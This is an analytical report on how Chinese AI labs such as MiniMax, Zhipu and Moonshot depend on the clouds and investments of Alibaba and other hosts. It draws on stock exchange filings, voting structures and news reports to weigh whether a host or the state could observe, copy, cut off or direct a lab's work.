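# Chinese AI labs' dependence on Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and state-linked clouds

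## The labs, their cloud hosts and the question of command

Chinese AI labs such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They rent much of the computing power they need from cloud companies, which sell time on AI processors in their data centers. Some of these cloud companies belong to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, conglomerates that also develop their own models and in some cases own shares in the labs that rent from them. Others belong to the Chinese state. A lab's host is the company that runs the data center where the lab trains its models or serves users.

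Renting computing from a shareholder is ordinary business, and OpenAI and Anthropic do it too. But if one lab pulls far ahead of its rivals, it matters much more who can tell that lab what to do with its models. The host has the lab's work on its own machines, and in China the state has close ties to many hosts. Does this create a channel of command, through which an outsider could direct the lab, or does it only let the outsider watch the lab and, as a last resort, switch it off?

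### The labs and their hosts

The Chinese field is crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) against dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Five of the independent labs need an introduction:

- Moonshot makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with about 2.7 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that a model learns in training, which together make up its weights). Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, described it as the largest open-weight model then available, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba and Tencent are among Moonshot's investors.
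- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.
- MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month. Alibaba holds a stake in it too.
- StepFun belongs to the same generation of startups. Osawa, in *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles*, lists it with Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI as the "six little dragons" of Chinese AI.
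- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It fits the rental pattern least well, because High-Flyer had bought thousands of Nvidia processors of its own before it founded the lab.

Money is one reason labs rent computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) in a year when its revenue was 724 million yuan. With losses that large, it cannot afford to build large data centers.

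Alibaba (with its Qwen models), ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu each have an in-house model team and run their own cloud. Both answer to the same chief executive, so there is no question of whether the host could command the lab. An independent lab, by contrast, has its own founders, board and shareholders, and is tied to its host by a contract and sometimes also a shareholding.

Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu AI Cloud belong to internet conglomerates. Huawei Cloud's parent also designs the Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The central government controls the three big telephone companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which run clouds of their own. Some labs also rent computing outside China. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business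 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Most of these hosts prefer Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, as do the labs. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI looked at the skills six Chinese AI companies were hiring for and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while trying out domestic processors. American export controls limit how many Nvidia chips a Chinese host can get.

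A cloud host can also sell access to a lab's models. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio offers GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models alongside Alibaba's own Qwen and charges by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* points out that free weights attract users who then pay the cloud company for computing. If a model's weights are public and its license allows it, the cloud company can sell access without the lab's help or knowledge.

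### How a lab uses a rented cluster

A cluster is a set of servers, often with eight AI processors in each, that a fast network ties together so that they can work on a single model. Renting one goes roughly like this:

1. The lab contracts for a number of processors over some period. It gets either whole physical machines ("bare metal") or virtual machines, which are portions of a server that the host's management software parcels out.
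2. It copies its training data and code onto storage in the data center. Its engineers log in from their own offices and may never see the building.
3. Training starts. The weights of a large model do not fit on one processor, so the program spreads them over the memory of hundreds or thousands. The processors work out small corrections to the weights and exchange them, over and over, for weeks or months.
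4. Every so often the program writes a checkpoint to storage: a full copy of the weights, plus the bookkeeping that it needs to resume. Processors fail regularly in a big run, and without checkpoints one failure could cost the lab everything since the start.
5. For inference (running the finished model), the lab loads the weights onto other servers, usually in many copies and possibly at more than one host. A user's question comes in over the internet, passes through the weights, and the answer goes back out.

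So at every stage the weights sit on the host's machines, in processor memory while the model is running and on disk the rest of the time. The host has physical custody of them, although it does not own them. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 2.7 trillion parameters take up 5.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

The setup determines how much of a lab's work the host's staff can access. They can routinely see how many processors are busy and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves. Reading the contents of the work takes more effort. With virtual machines, an administrator who controls the management software can in principle copy a machine's memory or disks. With bare metal, the lab runs its own operating system, but the host still controls the building, the network and usually the storage and the low-level software that starts the machine.

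Encryption protects stored checkpoints if only the lab holds the keys. It protects them less during computation, because ordinary processors have to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing partly solves this by using hardware to block even the machine's administrator from reading its memory. Recent Nvidia data center chips support it, but it has to be turned on, and the lab then has to trust the chipmaker instead of the host.

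Cloud contracts normally forbid the host from looking at customers' data, and a cloud company that stole from its customers would soon lose many of them. These restraints are real but not technical, and a government order or a large enough gain could outweigh them.

Changing a lab's work is much harder than reading or stopping it. One command can end a training run, but retraining the model for another purpose, or giving new orders to a few thousand of the lab's AI agents, takes people who understand the lab's code and methods, and they work for the lab.

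### What it would mean to be ahead

A takeoff lead is an advantage in AI that widens quickly because the leader's AI speeds up its own research. Suppose a lab is six months ahead, and its models then triple the pace of its research while its rivals' pace stays the same. Over the next six months, the lab makes eighteen months of progress at the old rate. Its rivals only reach the point where it started, so they are now eighteen months behind. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals, including states. A takeoff lead might grow into one, or it might stall first, or rivals might catch up by copying the leader.

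No Chinese lab has a lead of either kind in late 2026. On December 8 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind. Some of that change may come from the test, since the current version gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, on which Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

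Other estimates measure the gap in months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

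Kimi K3 shows why these estimates deserve some suspicion. Moonshot called it competitive with Fable 5, then Anthropic's best widely available model, and Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reported fears in Silicon Valley that the gap was down to weeks. Two days later, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a set of 41 software flaws, K3 never managed the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models averaged 20. These few tests cover only hacking, but the results are hard to reconcile with a gap of weeks. At the other extreme, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, put the difference in performance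 at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record.

Computing power is one reason to expect the Americans to stay ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A Chinese lead in an AI takeoff is therefore hypothetical, but still worth considering. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for safety. Their answer depends on how much Chinese capability is homegrown and how much relies on American models and smuggled chips, since progress in the reliant part would slow too. Chinese labs could also take the lead by finding a better method first.

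### Four powers over a lab

People who say that Alibaba or Beijing "controls" a lab may mean any of four things.

- **Observing**: knowing what the lab is doing, how large its training runs are, how good its unreleased models are, perhaps what its users type.
- **Copying**: taking the weights. Whoever has them and enough chips can run the model without the lab.
- **Withholding computing power**: slowing the lab down or stopping it.
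- **Directing**: deciding what the lab trains, what its models work on and for whom.

Only directing is command in the full sense. Copying comes closest, because whoever holds a copy can use the model for anything, including AI research, and a few weeks of that could be very valuable in a fast takeoff. But the copy starts to go out of date at once, and the people who know how to make the next model are still at the lab. Copying also matters only for weights the lab hasn't released, such as those of Kimi K3's unfinished successor, since K3's own weights are already public.

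An outsider could get these powers through the lab's shares, data center or chip supply, or through the law. The table shows which powers each could provide in principle.

| | Observe | Copy | Withhold computing power | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Accounts and, with a board seat, plans | Only if the lab agrees | No, though an investor can refuse more money | Yes with a controlling stake; a small stake brings votes and perhaps vetoes |
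| Hosting | Usage always, contents with some effort | Yes, unless encryption prevents it | Yes, within minutes | Not by itself |
| Chip supply | Little after the sale | No, short of a hidden back door | Yes, but slowly, through new chips, spare parts and software updates | Not by itself |
| Law | Yes, by demanding information | Yes, by ordering the lab or the host to hand over the weights | Yes, by an order to the host or the supplier | Yes, if the order reaches the lab's managers and they obey |

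The qualifier "Not by itself" in the table matters because a host that can stop a training run can also threaten to, and a lab with no other host might comply. The strength of such a threat depends on whether the lab has a second host, how long a move would take, whether it keeps a copy of its weights elsewhere, and how the contract ends. A host that is also a large shareholder can use both positions to put pressure on the lab. Legal power works differently, since a state can send its order either to the lab or directly to the host.

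The evidence varies widely in quality. Stock exchange filings are the most reliable, because listed companies are legally responsible for their contents, but MiniMax and Zhipu were the only independent labs that had listed by late 2026. The evidence on Moonshot's dealings with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu is mostly news reports. Records of state ownership of clouds, city computing centers and investment funds rank next, followed by American and Chinese chip rules and the technical record of what developers have trained and served on Ascend. Chinese statutes and past cases of the state disciplining technology companies come after these, and bear on what officials could order and whether anyone would refuse. Theory ranks last, but it is the only guide to who would command a lab in a fast takeoff, since no lab has yet been through one.

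## What MiniMax's and Zhipu's stock exchange filings disclose

Since their listings, MiniMax and Zhipu have had to publish accounts, name their large shareholders and report how much of their purchasing goes to their biggest suppliers. Auditors check the annual accounts but not the half-year ones, and figures for future years are the companies' own estimates.

The listing rules are meant to protect investors' money, so the filings contain mostly financial information. Readers can use them to make a reasonable estimate of how much MiniMax relies on Alibaba's servers, and to determine exactly which shareholders could outvote others. The rules don't require a lab to disclose where it stores its weights, which chips its hosts use, what the hosts' engineers can access or how much notice a host must give before ending a contract, so readers can't tell from the filings whether Alibaba could copy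 an unreleased MiniMax model.

### MiniMax's bill at Alibaba Cloud

MiniMax began using Alibaba Cloud in 2022 and spent little there for three years. In 2025 its purchases rose more than sevenfold. The figures below come from MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular it sent to shareholders in August, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

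| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from Alibaba Cloud | 3.1 | 10.0 | 75.9 |
| Research and development expense | 70.0 | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| Purchases as a share of that expense | 4% | 5% | 30% |
| Revenue | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax bought another $75.6 million of services from Alibaba Cloud, almost as much as in all of 2025. Its purchases rose from $17.6 million in the last quarter of 2025 to an average of $37.8 million a quarter. Revenue also grew, to $116.6 million for the half year, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Alibaba purchases equaled 65% of revenue, down from 96% in 2025.

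The 30% in the table is MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba divided by its research and development expense, which is not the same as Alibaba's share of MiniMax's computing. The expense includes researchers' salaries, which makes the percentage too low as an estimate of that share. The purchases also include inference for users, which companies normally book as a cost of sales, and this makes the percentage too high.

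MiniMax's annual report allows a better estimate of Alibaba's share of its purchases in 2025, which was probably between 19% and 23.3%. The largest supplier accounted for 23.3% of purchases and the five largest for 57.5%. Alibaba was one of the five, but MiniMax doesn't give its rank, so its share was 23.3% at most. MiniMax's operating costs that year, including wages, were about $400 million, and the $75.9 million it spent with Alibaba is 19% of that. Alibaba's share of purchases was therefore at least 19%, unless MiniMax also bought a lot of equipment that isn't counted in those costs. Probably no more than one supplier was larger, because three suppliers with at least 19% each would leave at most 0.5% for the other two of the five.

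Alibaba was MiniMax's largest or second-largest supplier in 2025, accounting for about a fifth of its purchases. Alibaba's share of MiniMax's spending on computing may have been higher, because purchases can also include things like advertising.

In 2024, MiniMax's largest supplier, which it doesn't name, accounted for 28.0% of its purchases and was almost certainly not Alibaba. MiniMax bought $10.0 million from Alibaba that year. If that had been 28.0% of its purchases, they would have totaled only $36 million, but it spent $189 million on research and development. In 2025, its research and development expense rose by $63.8 million and its purchases from Alibaba rose by $65.9 million, which suggests that most of the growth in its computing went to Alibaba. MiniMax said it had compared several cloud companies and given Alibaba more of the work because of price, technical compatibility and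 reliability.

This is evidence of growing dependence, but also of some freedom. MiniMax made a minor supplier one of its top two within a year, so it isn't locked into one host. However, adding new work at a second host is easier than moving existing work out of the first, and MiniMax has yet to show that it can move existing work quickly.

### The $1.2 billion ceiling

Alibaba is a large shareholder in MiniMax, so their cloud contract counts as a connected transaction, and MiniMax must set an annual cap on what it will spend. It originally set the caps at $115 million for 2026, $125 million for 2027 and $135 million for 2028. On August 26, 2026, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud agreed to raise them to $300 million, $400 million and $500 million. TechNode reported that this raised the total cap for the three years by 220%, to $1.2 billion.

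MiniMax may not spend more than $300 million at Alibaba Cloud in 2026 without going back to its shareholders. The cap doesn't require it to spend anything, and it may spend far less. The old cap was clearly too low, because MiniMax would have reached it in early October at the pace of its first-half spending.

The size of the new cap follows from money that MiniMax raised in July. Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reported that the company would put 80% of it into AI infrastructure and model research, including new-generation processors and fast networks. After costs, that is about $1.62 billion, which MiniMax plans to spend by the end of 2027. Gram Capital, the independent financial adviser that MiniMax hired to assess the caps, spread the sum over 17.5 months, which gives $92.6 million a month. It then assumed that 30%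 of this, or $27.8 million a month, would go to Alibaba. Adding five and a half months of the new spending to double the first half's purchases gives, in millions of dollars:

2 × 75.6 + 5.5 × 27.8 ≈ 304

That is close to the cap of $300 million. MiniMax raised the cap by a third for 2027 and by a further quarter for 2028, roughly in line with past growth in its research spending.

The 30% figure is the weak point because Gram Capital based it on the 2025 ratio of Alibaba purchases to research and development expense, and MiniMax is not obliged to divide the new money the same way. If MiniMax buys its own processors or rents from other clouds, Alibaba will get less. To use the whole cap, MiniMax would have to spend $224.4 million at Alibaba in the second half of 2026, about three times as much as in the first half.

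By August 21, five weeks after raising the money, MiniMax had spent about $93 million of the portion for infrastructure and research, at roughly the planned rate.

MiniMax set aside about $338 million of the proceeds from its January listing for AI infrastructure for model research, and it had spent all of it by August 21. Its purchases from Alibaba over that period probably came to no more than $140 million, even if they had run at the full rate of the new cap since the start of July. Unless MiniMax paid Alibaba far in advance, more than half of this money probably went to other clouds or equipment makers.

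Alibaba also pays MiniMax to use its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers back without holding the weights. Alibaba bought $341,244 of this service in 2025 and $501,704 in the first half of 2026. MiniMax paid Alibaba about 150 times as much as it received from Alibaba in that half year.

The two companies also raised the caps on these sales, from $0.65 million to $7.5 million for 2026 and from $1.5 million to $33 million for 2028. MiniMax expects Alibaba to integrate MiniMax's text and reasoning models deeply into its own software. The 2026 cap is based on sales to Alibaba nearly doubling every month in the second half of the year. Gram Capital defended this by pointing to a jump of 80% to 90% in income from business customers after MiniMax launched a model in 2025, but that happened once, and the forecast requires six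 such jumps in a row. Even if sales reach the 2028 cap, Alibaba will remain far more important to MiniMax as a supplier than as a customer.

### Who has the votes at MiniMax

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax has shrunk even as MiniMax's spending on Alibaba Cloud has grown. Alibaba owned 13.66% of MiniMax shortly before the listing, 12.65% in April 2026 and 11.36% by August. It didn't sell any shares, and held 39,662,627 in both April and September. The last drop came from a July share sale, in which MiniMax issued 35.6 million new shares to outside investors, according to its *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026). In June, as the first restrictions on selling were about to expire, Eastmoney's *MiniMax解禁在即 阿里、米哈游两大战略股东表示长期看好* (2026) reported that Alibaba and another large investor, the video game company miHoYo, meant to stay for the long term.

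Alibaba's voting power is smaller still, because MiniMax has two classes of shares. Ordinary (Class A) shares carry one vote each. Only the two founders, Yan Junjie (chairman and chief executive) and Yun Yeyi (president), hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The table uses the annual report's method with share counts from August 2026. Its last column shows what the voting power would be if Yan lost his ten-vote rights and Yun kept hers.

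| | Share of the company | Votes on most matters | Votes if Yan's ten-vote rights ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 22.7% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| Yun Yeyi | 3.1% | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| Alibaba | 11.4% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Everyone else | 62.9% | 20.4% | 53.3% |

Alibaba has 3.7% of the votes, so it cannot stop Yan from choosing the board. On a few reserved matters, such as changing the company's constitution or appointing independent directors and auditors, every share carries one vote. Alibaba has 11.4% of the votes on those matters, half as many as Yan. Even if MiniMax issued all the new shares that its shareholders have authorized, and the holders of the July bonds swapped them for shares, Yan would still have about 64% of the votes on other matters.

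Yan's voting majority depends on his staying in office, though. According to MiniMax, the ten-vote rights end if their holder dies, leaves the board, or, in the stock exchange's judgment, can no longer do the job or is no longer fit for it. His shares would then carry one vote each, and nobody would have a majority. Alibaba couldn't cause this with its own votes, but anyone able to force Yan off the board could end his control of the company without buying any shares.

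Alibaba also has a seat on MiniMax's board. Chen Yingjie, who runs Alibaba's strategic investment department, is one of nine directors. He has no management role at MiniMax, and his single vote gives Alibaba little control. But the seat normally gives Alibaba an early view of plans and budgets, in addition to what it can observe from hosting MiniMax.

### What the rules on connected transactions restrain

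Hong Kong's rules treat a shareholder with 10% or more of a company as connected to it. The worry is that such a shareholder will use its influence to sell to the company at inflated prices or buy from it too cheaply. For a contract as large as MiniMax's with Alibaba Cloud, the rules work roughly as follows:

1. The two sides sign a written agreement with a pricing policy and an annual cap.
2. Directors with a stake in the deal stay out of the board's decision. Chen abstained.
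3. The independent directors and an outside adviser give the shareholders their opinion of the terms.
4. The shareholders vote, and the connected shareholder abstains.
5. The independent directors and the auditors review the dealings every year. If spending is about to pass the cap, the company has to go through the whole procedure again.

MiniMax's shareholders approved both Alibaba agreements on September 15 with 99.99% of the votes, according to the company's announcement of the results, *于2026年9月15日（星期二）举行的股东特别大会的投票表决结果* (2026). Alibaba and the trustee that holds shares for employees abstained.

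Under the rules, the "independent shareholders" who may vote need only be independent of Alibaba. Yan and Yun could therefore vote, and their Class B shares carried 811 million of the 925 million votes cast, enough to approve or reject the deal against the wishes of everyone else. The cloud agreement would have passed without them, since holders of ordinary shares cast 113.9 million votes in favor and 45,620 against.

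At the same meeting, 8.4% of the ordinary-share votes were against letting the directors issue more new shares, which would dilute existing owners. Investors seem to worry about dilution but hardly at all about the company's dependence on Alibaba.

Alibaba charges MiniMax by its own price list, which it can change. Before a new deal, MiniMax compares Alibaba's prices with those of at least two unrelated suppliers, and it repeats the comparison twice a year for its main services. If it finds a large gap, senior managers consider whether to renegotiate. Gram Capital tested this system by picking one purchase from each of the first three quarters of 2026 and comparing each with two similar purchases from unrelated companies. It found Alibaba's prices no worse, though three purchases are a small sample of a business worth more than $75 million. The test also showed that MiniMax bought comparable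 services from companies other than Alibaba in all three quarters.

Gram Capital also relied on an assurance from MiniMax's directors that there were no secret agreements or unspoken understandings with anyone about the new caps. That assurance would probably be false if a side deal gave Alibaba some influence over MiniMax's research in return for computing. The directors are responsible for the assurance, but nobody outside the companies has checked it.

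All of this protects MiniMax's shareholders from overpaying, but it doesn't prevent Alibaba's engineers from reading data on a disk or oblige Alibaba to keep the machines running. MiniMax acknowledges the second risk, warning that its cloud suppliers may restrict its access or end their contracts, which could temporarily interrupt its service to users and leave it with the cost of finding replacements. Losing a large training cluster in the middle of a run could be much worse, especially if no other host had thousands of suitable processors free.

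If Alibaba cut MiniMax off, it would hurt the value of its own stake in the company, worth about $1.4 billion at the July share price, and lose a customer that may soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Those are normally good reasons to keep serving MiniMax, even though the two compete on models. They would matter much less if MiniMax were far ahead in AI and Alibaba thought that the lead was worth more than the shares.

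Under these rules, a deal with Alibaba above the cap would have to wait for a vote or a waiver from the exchange, while MiniMax could sign a contract of the same size at once with a host that owned none of its shares. The vote on the new caps came 20 days after MiniMax announced them, on top of the time it took to prepare them. A lab in a takeoff might want ten times its usual computing within days.

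The protection may also be temporary. If MiniMax issues all the shares it is now allowed to issue, Alibaba's stake will fall to 9.46%, below the 10% line. MiniMax might then no longer have to disclose what it pays Alibaba or ask its shareholders for approval, even if the bill had reached $500 million a year. Any cloud host that keeps its stake in a listed lab below 10% can normally avoid these rules from the start.

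### Zhipu's many suppliers

Zhipu spreads its purchases more widely. According to its pre-listing disclosures, its largest supplier's share of purchases fell by more than half in three years, while the top five suppliers' combined share hardly changed.

| Share of Zhipu's purchases | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier | 33.1% | 16.4% | 15.6% | 13.4% |
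| Five largest suppliers | 54.5% | 53.6% | 47.3% | 50.2% |

The other four suppliers in the top five averaged about 5% each in 2022 and 9% in the first half of 2025. Zhipu's research and development expense grew 26-fold between 2022 and 2024, from 84 million yuan to 2.2 billion, so the company probably spread its purchases by adding suppliers as it grew rather than dropping old ones.

Zhipu describes these companies only by type, such as sellers of computing time and hardware, makers of servers and network equipment, firms that clean data or evaluate models, and marketing agencies. The supplier with 13.4% could be a cloud company or a server maker. A single cloud could also supply more than 13.4% of Zhipu's computing, since the total includes marketing and data work. Two suppliers might also be reselling time in the same data center. The figures show that Zhipu divides its spending among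 many companies, which is good but incomplete evidence that no single host could stop its work.

Zhipu counts its reliance on outside computing among its major risks. It warned investors that an interruption in supply or a change in prices could hurt its business. The risk it describes does not involve a supplier telling it what to build.

Zhipu also has a commercial reason to keep its distance from the big cloud companies. It told investors that some corporate customers prefer an independent supplier because they don't want to buy AI from a conglomerate that competes with them, or come under its influence. Zhipu would lose that advantage if it came to look like an arm of Alibaba or Tencent.

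Zhipu also sells its models differently from MiniMax. In the first half of 2025, 85% of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. Copies of those models are therefore in many data centers that no cloud host controls, so a host's possession of a model matters mainly while the model is still in training.

Zhipu's founders have less control over their company than Yan has over his. Zhipu has no ten-vote shares. Five people and three companies agreed to vote together, and before the listing they held 33.03% of the shares. The sale of new shares has since diluted their stake. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, so a bloc of 33.03% could stop these if about 1% of the shares were not voted. On ordinary matters, including the election of directors, the other shareholders,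 who include state investors, could outvote the bloc if they acted together.

No host has a majority of the votes at either company. To impose a decision on MiniMax, an outsider would have to persuade Yan, pressure him or get him removed. Alibaba has some leverage because it supplies about a fifth of the company's purchases. Any single supplier has less leverage over Zhipu, but an outsider could act without the founders' consent if it won the support of enough other shareholders.

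## What news reports say about Moonshot and the clouds of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

Moonshot isn't listed and doesn't publish accounts. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that it has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. Until it publishes a prospectus, the evidence on its ties to Alibaba consists of one disclosure by Alibaba and a handful of news stories based mostly on anonymous sources. Many articles repeat those stories, so a widely repeated claim may come from only two or three people.

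### The 2024 investment

The best evidence is a sentence in Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) stating that Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot's preferred stock for a stake of about 36%. Holders of preferred stock usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or someone buys it, and they often have vetoes over certain decisions. Alibaba didn't say which rights it had.

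Two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Alibaba paid just under half of the $800 million in cloud credits, meaning prepaid time on its computers. The brokerage Futu republished the article as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Alibaba declined to comment, so the claim about credits rests on two anonymous sources, unlike the 36%, which is an official figure.

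The two accounts don't match exactly. The Financial Times put Moonshot's valuation at $2.5 billion, at which $800 million would buy 32% of the company. Alibaba's figure is a total for the financial year, so Alibaba may have bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price.

An exchange of computing for shares works roughly like this:

1. The cloud company and the lab agree on a price for the lab's shares.
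2. The cloud company pays part of the price in cash, which the lab can spend on anything.
3. It puts the rest into an escrow account, a holding account that the lab can't draw on freely. One of the Financial Times' sources said that this money never reaches the lab.
4. The lab trains its models in the cloud company's data centers, and the escrow account pays the bills. The cloud company counts these payments as revenue, although the money was its own to begin with.
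5. When the credits run out, the lab has to pay cash or sell more shares. The cloud company keeps the shares it already has.

Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals with American labs, but gave them cash on the understanding that the labs would spend it on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

In China in early 2024, cloud credits were worth more to an AI lab than cash, although they are normally worth less because the lab can spend them in only one place. American rules had stopped Nvidia from selling its advanced chips there, so even a lab with $400 million had to find someone who already owned enough of them in one cluster. Alibaba had ordered large numbers of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips before the rules tightened. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," a Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times, adding that Alibaba had a cluster of 10,000 processors.

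Renting 10,000 processors costs about $175 million a year, at an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour. Moonshot's credits would have paid for that many processors for a little over two years.

Alibaba had its own reasons to pay in cloud credits. Its cloud business had been growing slowly since 2022, and its chips would lose value once Nvidia released better ones. The credits let Alibaba get shares in Moonshot in return for the use of machines it had already bought. They also kept those machines busy and added to cloud revenue, though Alibaba gave up what it could have earned by renting the same scarce machines to someone else.

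Foreign funds such as Tiger Global and SoftBank had financed the previous generation of Chinese AI companies. By 2024, domestic internet companies, which also sold the labs cloud services, had largely taken their place. A person with knowledge of the deals said that this left the labs with less power to negotiate the price of those services.

### Alibaba's stake since then

Alibaba hasn't published an updated figure for its stake in Moonshot. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Ant Group, the payments company, as its only significant investment at the end of March. Alibaba may still have held its Moonshot shares then, because Hong Kong's usual threshold for a significant investment is 5% of a company's total assets. For Alibaba, that is almost $14 billion, more than all of Moonshot was worth at the start of the year.

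Moonshot's later funding rounds allow an estimate of Alibaba's stake. Most of the amounts below come from *Moonshot AI*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The amount for early 2026 is the $3.9 billion that Moonshot raised in six months, according to Digital Today (2026), minus the December and May rounds. The last column assumes that Alibaba neither bought nor sold shares after February 2024, and that each valuation includes the new money.

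| Round | Raised | Reported valuation | Alibaba's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 36% |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion | 33% |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | 29% |
| Early 2026 | about $1.4 billion | about $10 billion | 25% |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 22% |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 20% |

In the July round, for example, new investors got 3.5/35, or 10%, of the company, so every existing stake shrank by a tenth.

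Alibaba's real stake is probably above 20%, because it bought more shares. LatePost reported that Alibaba took part in the December round, according to The Star's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026), and Deep News (2026) reported that Alibaba and other existing shareholders jointly led a round in February. The stake could be lower if Alibaba has sold shares privately. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that by September Moonshot was raising money again, at a valuation of $50 billion.

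In 2024, Alibaba could probably have blocked a Moonshot merger on its own, because its 36% stake gave it more than a third of the votes. Its stake has since fallen to somewhere above 20%, so it has probably lost that power unless its preferred shares carry a separate veto.

WireScreen (2026), a company that traces ownership through Chinese corporate records, found that Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder and chief executive, holds 51.8% of its Beijing company. This is almost certainly not his share of the whole business, because by the estimate in the table, everyone who held shares before mid-2024, apart from Alibaba, now has less than 40% between them.

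The likely explanation is that outside investors held their shares in a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Under this common arrangement, the founder appears on the Chinese company's register while contracts pass most of the value to the parent. Sacra cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 13 that Moonshot was shutting down the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes into its main Chinese company. Chinese regulators had pushed for the change. Once it is complete, the Chinese register should show ownership more accurately, and Yang may have less than half of the shares. He could still have a majority of the votes if his shares carry extra voting rights, as Yan Junjie's do at MiniMax.

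Shareholders have some say over Moonshot's plans. In July, Moonshot sent its investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It isn't clear whether Alibaba could have blocked the listing on its own. Even if it could, that veto would not let it decide what Moonshot trains. Hong Kong generally requires early investors to give up their special rights when a company lists, so Alibaba's vetoes may not last much longer.

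### The 20,000 Nvidia chips

On July 31, 2026, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips belonging to or supplied by Alibaba. The report is the main public evidence that Alibaba hosts Moonshot on a large scale.

Rooprai, who summarized it for Reuters, wrote that the chips provide "a key portion" of the computing power behind the Kimi models. The Next Web made the stronger claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on them. The Reuters wording is safer, since a key portion could be a third of Moonshot's computing or most of it, and Moonshot could have used the chips for experiments, for serving users or for only part of K3's training. Moonshot reportedly had other sources of computing power too, including newer Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

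Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, but an Alibaba spokesperson told Reuters that the alleged supply of H200s to Moonshot was "completely groundless". According to The Next Web, Alibaba didn't deny that there was an arrangement for 20,000 chips, and it declined to say which chips Moonshot was using. Reuters could not confirm Bloomberg's report. Moonshot couldn't be reached outside business hours, and Nvidia and the American government didn't immediately respond.

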